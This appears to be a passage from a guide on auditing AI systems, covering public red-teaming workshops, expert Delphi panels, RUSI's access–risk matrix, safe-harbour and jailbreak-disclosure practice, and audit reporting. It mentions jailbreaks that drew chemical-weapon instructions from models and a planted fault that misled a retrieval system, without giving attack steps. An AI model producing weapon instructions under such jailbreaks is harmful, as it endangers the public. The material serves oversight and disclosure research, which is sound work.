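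Facilitators have to keep participants critical without giving them the answers. Rezk and colleagues planted a fault to test this, adding the words "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" to an unrelated person's biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. Participants had come to trust the model after it did well on earlier tasks. They accepted the results at first, and became suspicious only after facilitators had urged them several times to look more closely. Organisers who plant a fault will learn what their group tends to miss, but they must tell participants about it afterwards. Facilitators should also note whether each finding came before or after a hint.

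A finding is usable only if someone else can check it. The record should include the whole conversation, the date, the version of the system, and the participant's reason for objecting, in their own words. The auditor should then repeat the prompt several times with small changes. When testers in Singapore made a model choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, it may have picked the group named first. IMDA suggests reversing the order to check for this.

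Someone then has to judge each finding, which IMDA calls the hardest part of its project. Annotators accepted 49% of the 829 replies that testers flagged in English and 67% of the 1,380 in other languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that the testers' language skills also played a part. Some of the gap could also come from stricter marking in English, because IMDA's associates judged the English replies while one annotator per country judged the rest.

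At least two people should label each finding separately, with the option to mark it "unclear", and the report should state how often they disagreed. People can disagree without either of them being wrong. One tester flagged a reply that advised a man from Bihar, in India, to look for a partner in Bihar's cities. IMDA thought the advice might be reasonable, since many people there want a partner from a similar background.

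Finally, the organisers should report back to participants before publication. They should tell participants which of their findings the labellers accepted and what the company says it will do, and let them add a dissent. Participants may also notice where a summary has made a specific complaint vague.

### A day with 40 people

For the school chatbot, the organisers might invite 20 pupils aged 16 to 18, ten parents and ten teachers. The participants would work in eight groups of five, each with a facilitator. Pupils should sit apart from teachers so that they can speak freely, and at least one group of parents should test the chatbot in a language other than English. Only adults should test its replies about self-harm, with a counsellor in the building.

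| Time | What happens | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30–10.15 | Participants read the sponsor's written promises, give consent and note their own worries about the chatbot | Concerns in participants' own words |
| 10.15–10.45 | Facilitators show how to test the chatbot and what a useful report looks like | One practice report each |
| 10.45–11.15 | Groups sort the concerns and vote | Five priorities |
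| 11.30–12.45 | Groups test their own priorities | Flagged replies with reasons |
| 12.45–1.30 | Lunch, while organisers look for priorities that nobody has tested | Tasks for the afternoon |
| 1.30–2.30 | Groups test the gaps, hold longer conversations and meet one planted fault | More flagged replies, and a check on what groups miss |
| 2.45–3.45 | Groups discuss 20 flagged replies: who could suffer, how badly, and what should change | Ranked concerns, with dissents |
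| 3.45–4.30 | Groups compare rankings, and organisers reveal the planted fault, give a date for reporting back and pay everyone | A shared list of concerns |

At the Glasgow rate, seven hours would cost £112 a person, or £4,480 for 40 people. The published cases give a rough idea of what to expect from the workshops.

| Exercise | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 50 minutes a session | More than 165,000 messages |
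| Singapore, in person, 2024 | 54 | Half a day | 2,209 flagged replies, 1,335 accepted |
| Singapore, online, 2024 | 308 | Any time over 12 days | 3,104 flagged replies, 1,887 accepted |
| PHAWM search workshops, 2025 | 21 | Two and a half hours | 18 kinds of concern |

Singapore's in-person testers averaged about 25 accepted findings each, and its online testers about six. At those rates, 40 people would produce roughly 245 to 990 findings. The organisers should plan for the lower figure, because pupils and parents have less practice at probing language than linguists do, and long conversations take up time. Many findings will also be duplicates. IMDA does not report how many of its own were, but if one in five of the 245 is distinct, the day would produce about 50 separate problems.

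A few participants will probably find most of the failures. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports on 71 students who tried to make AI systems fail, both with and without AI assistance. Many did not succeed either way. Participants who find nothing in the morning can still contribute a good deal to the afternoon's discussion.

Labelling takes longer than the workshop. If two labellers each judge about 400 flagged replies, at three minutes per reply, they will need about 40 hours in total. Organisers who do not plan for this time will have flagged replies that nobody has checked.

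### Volunteers are not a sample

Workshop participants have chosen to attend and are looking for faults. So if the 40 participants send 3,000 messages and the labellers accept 245 findings, it would be wrong to report that the chatbot fails 8% of the time. Pupils doing homework might see failures far less often, or more often if they ask about things no participant thought of. To estimate a failure rate, the auditor has to use the findings to build a test with realistic messages.

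Organisers can misreport their own results. IMDA states that 55.6% of "all prompts" about race, religion or ethnicity in the English challenge produced a biased reply, but its own table gives that figure as the share of flagged replies that annotators accepted. The figure therefore measures how often annotators agreed with testers. The report does not count the replies that testers thought were fine.

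A workshop that finds no problems is also only weak evidence that a system is safe, as the planted biography showed. But some findings are useful even if nobody knows how common the problem is. If one pupil points out that her father can read her conversations, the company can confirm it in five minutes and fix it for everyone.

### When the sponsor keeps the results

Participants usually have no power over what happens to their findings. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried, for example, to make a meal planner give dangerous advice about food. The organisers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software for an unnamed government partner at a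 security conference that October. The team also had to judge how useful NIST's list of AI risks was for this kind of work.

The team wrote a report, but the sponsor never released it, as one member confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that people familiar with the matter told WIRED the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment. The testers had reportedly found some of the categories in NIST's list too vague to use, which would have been useful for buyers of AI software to know.

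Sponsors can also ignore the results. With PHAWM's tool, the organisation that starts the audit collects the verdicts and decides what to do about them. A hospital could collect twenty fail verdicts and still buy the software. It may have good reasons, but participants should be able to read those reasons.

Both problems are easier to prevent than to fix. Before the workshop, the sponsor should promise in writing to publish the findings by a certain date and to respond to each one. If it misses the date, participants should be free to publish their own notes, except for any details that would help an attacker.

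### Participation as decoration

Critics say that companies involve the public mainly to look responsible, and there is some evidence for this. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed people who work on AI systems. About 32% said that their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. Most outside involvement was testing prototypes or ease of use, and by that stage the important decisions have usually been made. *Participatory AI & Social Justice* (Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) says that participation can even be "a mask for hidden labour". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports concern that red teaming is sometimes done more for show than to reduce risk.

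Supporters of participation can unintentionally encourage companies to overstate what it shows about safety. One of PHAWM's researchers described participatory auditing as "a potential new selling point for AI", because a company could say that a diverse range of people had vetted its product, making it much safer. The 17 participants struggled to measure impacts, so their work doesn't support that claim, however good their ideas were.

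Kennedy and colleagues reply that relying on a company's own testers is worse, because they are often too similar to each other and work from the company's list of harms. A public body can recruit from a whole country and set its own agenda. Small companies also get testing that they could not otherwise afford. Several of these researchers organised the exercises they recommend, but the Singapore case supports them to some extent. Its participants had no say over the release of any model, but they still got caste added to the list of things to test. IMDA has also run a second round, described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI apps leak data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that what worked in English did not always work in regional languages.

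Others accept the criticism and want to give participants more power. Holstein would bring in people who know the work before anyone builds the tool, so they can help define success. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, speaking at the same event, suggested permanent advisory councils from affected groups. A council can check months later what happened to a complaint it made, which a group that meets only once cannot do. But its members may grow close to the company over the years, so it would still help to hold workshops with new people.

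The critics are right about much of current practice, but their complaint is mostly about workshops that come too late and bind nobody. A reader can often recognise these from the published report:

- It gives the number of participants and their countries but few of their findings.
- The company had already fixed the release date, or had already released the product.
- All the participants were users or enthusiasts, although the system makes decisions about other people.
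- The company wrote every task, and no participant's concern led to a new test.
- Nobody outside the company labelled the findings.
- Participants did not see the report before it came out.

The best evidence that a workshop had an effect is a list of its findings with the company's response to each. It is a good sign if the company rejected some of them, because a company that reports accepting every finding has probably left out the ones it disliked.

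## Consulting experts

Auditors and policymakers consult specialists when they can't answer a question by testing a system or interviewing the people it affects. Pupils and parents can tell an auditor what the school chatbot has done to them, but they can't estimate the chance that criminals will steal the conversations on the company's servers, or predict how companies would respond to a law that let inspectors read those conversations.

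### When to ask and when to test

Nobody can measure the chance that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital will succeed, to take an example from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Researchers can't experiment on real criminals, and watching one hospital would not help much, because a single attack could succeed whether the success rate is 20% or 90%. New risks have the same problem, because few incidents have happened yet and companies disclose only some of them.

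Experts can also help design policy. If a law let companies choose their own auditors, for example, an accounting specialist could predict how companies would shop around. But how long a product launch should wait for an audit depends partly on what people value, and a specialist's opinion about that counts no more than anyone else's.

Expert opinion is poor evidence when a test could have answered the question. The chatbot's maker could ask ten child psychologists whether its replies to distressed pupils are safe, and they might well say yes after reading a few. Sending 300 test messages would show how often the replies fail. Existing records can also help, as the novices' conversations with the models did after the laboratory biology trial. Before asking experts, an auditor should check whether records or a test could answer the question within the budget. If neither could, the report should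 explain why.

Often the best approach is to measure part of a risk and ask experts to estimate the rest. In a 2025 study that Lorenz and Fritz re-ran, cybersecurity experts assumed that a given benchmark task was the hardest one a language model could solve. They then estimated the chance that someone using that model would succeed in developing malware, if the chance without any model was 25%. Anyone can test which tasks a model solves, so the study needed expert judgement only for the link between the benchmark and real crime.

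### Four ways to ask

| Method | What the organiser gets | Main weakness | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Ideas and objections, quickly | Confident speakers steer the rest, and nobody knows how many agree | Early on, when the right questions are unclear |
| Interviews | Candid detail that people would not give in front of rivals | Each conversation differs, so answers are hard to compare | Sensitive subjects |
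| Survey | Many answers to the same question | Misreadings stay hidden, and nobody hears anyone else's reasons | Finding out how widely people hold a view |
| Structured elicitation | Estimates with reasons, before and after experts see each other's answers | Slow and expensive | Estimates that will drive an important decision |

Open discussion can leave little record for others to use. In November 2024, the think tank interface and the Oxford Martin School held a three-hour workshop on whether governments should force developers to give outsiders access to AI systems. The public summary, interface's *What Third-Party AI System Access Provisions, If Any, Should Be Mandated* (2024), lists the questions but none of the answers. The participants may have learned a lot, but policymakers who weren't there can't learn it from the summary.

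The Delphi method is the best-known form of structured elicitation. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The experts answer again and can change their estimates. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. Twelve experts who each spend six hours at $300 an hour would cost $21,600 in fees.

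*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). This is better than asking for a single rating because it lets an expert say that the harm will probably be moderate but might be enormous.

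The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but they put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking could be wrong, but average severities alone would have shown no difference between the two risks.

Saeri and colleagues stress that these percentages summarise what experts believe and are not real-world frequencies. They are also hard to combine. Even assuming practical countermeasures, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 5%, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 71% if the risks were independent, but only 5% if they all described the same events. The real risks overlap by an unknown amount, so a government that wants the overall probability should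 ask the panel to estimate it directly.

Some of the wording also caused trouble. The scale of harms had no entry for harm to AI systems themselves, and several experts commented that their ratings of that risk reflected confusion about the question. In the paper's summary of the scale, a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic". Organisers can find many such problems by trying the questions on a few people first.

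Auditors could also try using language models in place of experts. Lorenz and Fritz had models play all the experts and the facilitator. When they asted two leading models to predict how well an AI agent would do on a cybersecurity benchmark, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. But the models had seen other agents' scores, and an auditor who wants a benchmark score can run the benchmark. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. For quantities that nobody can measure, the models' estimates agreed with those of human panels on most questions and differed most where every panel was least certain.

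This does not justify replacing the human panel with AI models, but organisers could use the models to test their questions cheaply first. In one ransomware study, the models' estimates differed systematically from the human experts', and Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to an ambiguous question. An organiser who finds such a question can reword it before paying anyone to answer.

### Combining eight ratings

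Suppose eight specialists rate, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the harm that would follow if the school chatbot failed to raise an alert about a pupil in danger. Their ratings are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The median is 3.5, halfway between the fourth and fifth ratings, which makes the panel look moderately worried even though three of its members expect a catastrophe. The mean, 3.6, has the same problem. A panel that almost agreed, with four ratings of 3 and four of 4, would also have a median of 3.5.

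| Panel | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Near agreement | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |

The organiser should next read the reasons. Perhaps the four people who gave a 2 or a 3 assumed that a teacher would notice the next morning, while the others imagined a Friday night when the pupil had told only the chatbot. The panel would then have answered two different questions. In the second round, the organiser could ask them separately and might get a median of 3 for school nights and 5 for weekends. That would resolve most of the disagreement and show the company when it needs staff on duty.

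If the split survives, the report should describe it:

> Eight experts rated the harm. Four gave 2 or 3, one gave 4 and three gave 5. Those who gave lower ratings expected an adult to notice within a day, and those who gave higher ratings did not. Nobody changed their rating after reading the others' reasons.

The report should also say whether the groups differ in background, unless that would identify someone. If the three experts who gave a rating of five all treat suicidal teenagers, a policymaker may reasonably give their ratings more weight than the engineers' ratings. The report should give counts of people, not percentages, since "37.5% of experts" makes the panel sound much larger than it is.

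Means on scales like this are also a problem because they treat the steps between ratings as equal. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, "substantial" physical harm starts at one casualty and "catastrophic" harm at over a million deaths, so a 5 is far worse than a 3.

The organiser of an expert panel should choose between the median and the mean of the probability estimates before seeing them, so that nobody can pick the figure the sponsor prefers. If eight experts put the chance of a data theft next year at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 30%, the median is 2.5% and the mean is 8%. The median shows what a typical member of the panel thinks, while the mean is more affected by the two highest estimates. Either can be defensible. The organiser should also publish all eight estimates.

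### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Developers often cite security when they deny outside evaluators access. To make that argument more specific, the think tank RUSI set up a taskforce to map the security risks of each kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how the taskforce worked.

The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants discussed how to think about the risks in the first, matched risks to kinds of access in the second, and looked for ways to reduce those risks in the third. They included AI engineers, evaluators, red teamers, cybersecurity specialists and policy researchers, some of them from frontier developers. Including those consulted individually, 39 experts contributed. The authors asked for comments on drafts of the matrix between sessions. Participants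 and additional specialists reviewed the paper in January and February 2026, and RUSI published it in May. Google supported the project.

The consultation was an open discussion with repeated drafts rather than a Delphi process. The drafts helped because someone who didn't want to contradict a colleague during a call could write to the authors afterwards.

Hurel and colleagues count six kinds of access in their summary and seven in the chapter on the matrix, but the matrix itself has eight rows, partly because it separates training data and evaluation data, which share an entry elsewhere in their report. The columns cover seven security risks and one outcome, the use of the model to do harm. Four of the columns show how the matrix works. A dash means Hurel and colleagues did not consider the risk applicable.

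| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Bypassing of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Its internals, to read | High | Medium | High | – |
| Its internals, to change | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Its settings, such as the system prompt | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
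| Training data | – | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues' severity ratings measure how much the access contributes to a threat, not how much damage the threat would do. A rating is high if the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it, medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The accidental exposure of evaluation results is rated high, while the theft of a model by someone who can change its internals and strip out its safeguards is rated medium. A reader who takes "severity" literally would conclude that leaked test results are worse.

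The authors describe the ratings as "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and open to change with context. They based the ratings on research, public incidents and the workshops, but do not explain how they turned a discussion into a particular rating. The report does not include individual ratings, votes or dissenting views, so a "high" might reflect agreement among all 39 experts or the authors' judgement after a divided session.

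The ratings seem to need rechecking. In an earlier table, Hurel and colleagues link access to tools and outside connections with stolen credentials, which makes sense because this access includes login tokens. In the matrix, however, they mark that combination as not applicable. They also conclude that access to the model's answers and access to evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, but each of those rows contains a high rating, while the row for settings contains none. The matrix does support their other main conclusion, that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, because that row has four high ratings, more than any other.

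The matrix is useful as a checklist. An evaluator who asks to fine-tune a model can see which objections to expect and offer safeguards, such as working in a sealed environment with credentials that expire automatically. Writing the ratings into a contract or a law as limits on access would be a mistake, because they cover only the dangers of granting access. Hurel and colleagues argue in the text that evaluators need meaningful access, but the matrix has no column for what an audit would miss without it.

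RUSI could make the next version of its matrix more reliable with little extra work by asking each expert to rate the 47 cells privately. At 30 seconds a cell, this would take each expert about 24 minutes. Publishing the spread of their answers would show which ratings experts in the field agree on. Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to collect data on real incidents and use it to correct the matrix.

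### The 2024 workshop and the safe harbour

The contract protections that Hurel and colleagues suggest include a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre had already argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. That October, they and colleagues from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence held an online meeting of specialists on outside evaluation.

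Twelve people spoke on 28 October, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), they called for legal and technical protection for evaluators, more standardised and better coordinated evaluations, and shared terminology. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who began his career testing ordinary software for weaknesses, explained that software testers have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that no such rules existed for AI. If a flaw in a model affects every company that builds on it, the finder does not know whether to tell only the model's developer or those companies as well.

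Stanford HAI describes the conclusions as "areas of agreement among many speakers", a phrase that leaves out how many agreed and who disagreed. The speakers did differ on some points. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, thought finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software, while Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thought it was more complex. Two of the lawyers wanted agreed definitions, but Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon urged people to fix problems instead of arguing about definitions.

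The organisers had already proposed a safe harbour when they invited the speakers, so the speakers' agreement is weak evidence that it is the best remedy. Their experiences are better evidence that a problem existed. But Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said real examples of deterred research would be very helpful in making the case, which suggests advocates did not have many.

In 2025 a larger group turned these calls into a paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) sets out the paper's three proposals. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow rules of good conduct, such as protecting users' privacy. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. Because a trick that works on one model often works on others, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports on to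 every affected developer and keep a public record of how each one responded.

#### What companies and governments have adopted

The standard reporting form has made the most progress. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers then designed their own form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations.

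Longpre and colleagues ran this consultation well. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found, so the designers could watch where people got stuck instead of only asking for opinions. Because people who file reports wanted a short form and those who receive them wanted detail, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows only those that fit the case. Longpre and colleagues also list the changes they made in response to the advice.

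The tool went online as a demonstration in July 2026. At that stage it delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Anyone who wants a dozen developers to know about a flaw still has to send most of the reports themselves.

Progress on the safe harbour has come through voluntary commitments. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws, published a standard promise for companies to adopt. Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's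 Ilona Cohen, who had spoken at the 2024 workshop, told Johnson that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills on frontier AI in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by August. None of the ten contained a safe harbour for security researchers who use a frontier model in authorised work.

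Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found in August that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements, with no guarantee that they could ever publish or warn another developer. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a stake in the subject but also first-hand knowledge of it.

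Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 was the exception. Anyone could submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. This is close to what the 2024 speakers wanted, but government intervention may have done more to bring it about than two years of expert agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme to outside pressure, because Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly intervened to have access to the model suspended over its cyber abilities.

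The coordination center remains a proposal. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information with each other, but that gives the public no record of which flaws remain unfixed.

### What distorts a consultation

Organisers tend to invite people they know. Longpre and colleagues consulted 14 academics, 12 of whom worked at universities that also employed one of the authors, and they acknowledge that most of the organisations were North American or European. Hurel and colleagues thank 27 people by name but do not give their employers, so readers can't easily count how many worked for AI developers. The field is also small. Chowdhury, who gave the keynote in 2024, and Kevin Klyman, who helped to organise the 2024 workshop, are both on RUSI's list, and Klyman also contributed to FLARE-AI. Agreement between these consultations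 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be.

An organiser can reduce this bias by listing the relevant viewpoints before thinking of names. For the chatbot, the list might include a school nurse, an engineer from the night shift, a privacy lawyer and someone who thinks schools should not use chatbots at all. The report should give the number of people in each group, as Longpre and colleagues do, and how many declined. It should also show each group's answers separately. If developers rate the risk of theft as high and evaluators rate it as low, that difference is more informative than the average.

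A sponsor can shape the result of a consultation by choosing which question to fund, even if it doesn't influence the answers. Google, as a developer, had good reason to want a study of the risks of giving evaluators access, whereas a consumer group might have funded one on what developers can hide by refusing it. There is no sign that Google influenced any rating, but in its disclaimer RUSI says only that the views are not necessarily Google's. Saeri and colleagues state that their funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but had no influence on how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Every consultation should publish a statement this specific about its sponsor's role. The organiser should also choose the panel without the sponsor and publish the questions before anyone answers them.

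Seniority distorts experts' answers most in live discussion. An engineer who has watched alerts go unread at night will hesitate to contradict the head of security in front of thirty people. To reduce this effect, the organiser can have everyone write down an answer before the discussion starts, and circulate the answers without names. The panel then can't tell which claims come from people who have seen the logs, so the organiser can ask each expert to state whether an answer rests on direct experience, published evidence or a general impression. It also helps to include a few questions whose answers only the organiser knows, such as the share of planted failures that a company's monitors caught, because the responses show whose estimates tend to be accurate.

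Delphi's anonymity also reduces pressure to conform, but people who see the group's answers may still move towards the middle without having learned anything. Suppose eight ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 became 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 in the second round. If nobody had offered a new argument, the only effect would be that the ratings no longer showed that three members feared a catastrophe. Organisers should therefore publish the first round as well as the last, ask for a reason with every change, and stop once the answers settle, even if the experts still disagree.

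Written reports also need reviewers who had no part in the work, because outsiders are more likely to object. Some of RUSI's reviewers had taken part in the workshops, so they were partly reviewing their own ideas. Anyone who still disagrees with the final text should have a page in the report to explain why.

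## Turning findings into a report and recommendations

By the end of the school chatbot audit, the auditor may have thousands of test replies, a term of alert logs, notes from a workshop and ratings from eight specialists. A legislator has perhaps twenty minutes to read the report and can't repeat any of the work behind it. The report therefore has to show how far readers can trust each conclusion, and each recommendation has to name an action that a particular body can take.

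### What the report has to state

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of background facts to publish with any evaluation. The researchers drew the list from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with ten specialists. It has six headings, and auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of the work. The researchers then scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) under each heading.

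| Heading | Possible entry for the school chatbot | Average score of the 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Two engineers and a child psychologist; one engineer used to work for the company | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | Version 4.2, with the filters and standing instructions that pupils got in November | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 300 single messages and 100 long conversations, with two psychologists marking the replies | 1.15 |
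| Access and resources | Black-box access for 20 working days; one term's alert logs; nothing on training data | 0.35 |
| Integrity | A state education fund chose the auditor and paid $90,000 | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | An outside statistician checked the calculations; readers can send corrections to a listed address | 1.10 |

The reports described their tests fairly well but gave almost no information about who had chosen and paid the evaluators. Outside evaluators shared this failing with developers, since all seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and the government institutes scored zero for integrity. METR has since become much more open about its terms. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and explains why.

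None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would go out of date. For the chatbot, the auditor could write that the results expire when the company changes the model or its filters, or after twelve months, whichever comes first. The report should also state what the auditor did not examine, what the company cut, whether any conclusion depends on those cuts, and where team members disagreed.

Long descriptions of access can distract readers from how little an auditor found out, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An auditor who spent four months in a company's offices may have read the wrong files, and Goyal and colleagues found that extra access sometimes made lie detectors slightly worse at catching new kinds of lie. The report should therefore name the evidence behind each conclusion. Apollo Research says embedded evaluations may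 achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions, so it would also help to record which decision each finding was meant to inform and what the company then did.

The specialists whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought that other auditors used evaluation reports more than policymakers did. Policymakers tend to read them at a high level, so a limitation on page 40 may as well not exist. The safest place for it is the sentence that people will quote:

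> In November 2026, version 4.2 gave no harmful replies to 300 single messages, but it gave harmful replies in seven of 100 long conversations. The auditors tested only in English.

Full disclosure on an audit card takes time that small evaluators may not have, and readers can't easily check whether the entries are true. But an auditor who writes "no conflicts of interest" instead of leaving the subject out has made a claim that someone can later disprove.

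Some findings can't wait for a report. If the chatbot is giving pupils dangerous advice, the auditor needs to know whom to call at the company, and whom to call next if nobody there acts. GovAI recommends agreeing on such escalation routes for embedded assessments.

### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose none of the 300 single test messages drew a harmful reply and the company has no complaints on file. But three groups at the workshop recorded harmful replies late in long conversations, and five of eight psychologists expected this. Counting each source as one vote would give a two-to-two tie.

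It is better to ask whether each source could have revealed the problem. The complaints file probably couldn't, because few pupils complain. The test messages couldn't either, because the auditor sent them one at a time. So neither source contradicts the workshop's findings, which the auditor can check by running 100 conversations of forty messages each. Seven of these conversations contain a harmful reply, a failure rate of 7% with a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%.

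Separate failure rates for the two sets of tests are more useful than a combined one. Together, the tests produced seven failures in 400, or less than 2%, which is not the rate for either kind of use. If distressed pupils have 2,000 long conversations a term, a 7% rate means about 140 harmful ones, with an interval of roughly 60 to 280.

Other conflicts need different treatment:

- One failure that the auditor can reproduce disproves a claim of "never", however many clean tests there are.
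- If staff and logs disagree about what happened, the logs usually deserve more weight, provided the auditor has checked that they are complete. Staff are often better at explaining why it happened.
- A good measurement should override an expert's guess about the same quantity. The expert may still be right that the auditor measured the wrong thing.
- Evidence from the same origin should count once. If one team at the company wrote the incident log, the complaints summary and the staff survey, their agreement means little.

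If the conflict remains, the report should give both interpretations and describe the evidence that would decide between them. It should also state which interpretation each recommendation assumes. Often the same recommendation follows from both, and policymakers can then act on it without waiting for the dispute to end.

### From a finding to a recommendation

"Half of all night-time alerts waited until morning" is a finding. "The company should improve its monitoring" is a poor recommendation, because the company could comply by buying a larger screen. A usable one has five parts:

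1. **Cause.** The rota has nobody on duty between midnight and six.
2. **Body with the power to act.** The company's head of operations sets the rota. The school district can also require night cover when it renews the contract in June.
3. **Exact change.** A trained person opens every self-harm alert within an hour, at any time of day.
4. **Cost.** Six hours a night at $40 an hour is about $88,000 a year.
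5. **Sign that it worked.** In a random sample of 100 night alerts next term, staff opened at least 95 within the hour.

Most of the work in writing a recommendation is identifying the cause of the problem. If alerts were being missed because they went to an old email address, and the rota was already full, hiring more people would not fix the problem.

The report should also rate the strength of its evidence separately from the strength of its recommendations. Medical guideline panels do this with a system called GRADE. They rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the rating if, for example, the trials were biased, had inconsistent results, or involved different patients from those the guideline covers. The panel then decides whether to make its recommendation strong or conditional, based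 on the benefits and harms, the cost, and what patients value.

| | Strong recommendation | Conditional recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Good evidence** | Staff the night shift: the logs show the delays, and a late alert could cost a life | Replace the chatbot as a maths tutor: it clearly misses pupils' mistakes, but some schools have no other tutor to offer |
| **Weak evidence** | Show a helpline number after twenty messages: nobody has measured the benefit, but it costs almost nothing | Limit pupils to thirty minutes a day: experts suspect dependence, and a limit could cut off a pupil who needs help |

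GRADE panels are wary of making strong recommendations based on weak evidence and mostly reserve them for cases such as a threat to life. AI auditors will face serious threats with weak evidence more often than doctors do, because they have few randomised trials and AI systems change before anyone can finish one. A report that labels its evidence "low certainty" should also state that this does not mean low risk.

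### The break-in that California's law did not cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from that September, lists four kinds of incident:

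- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
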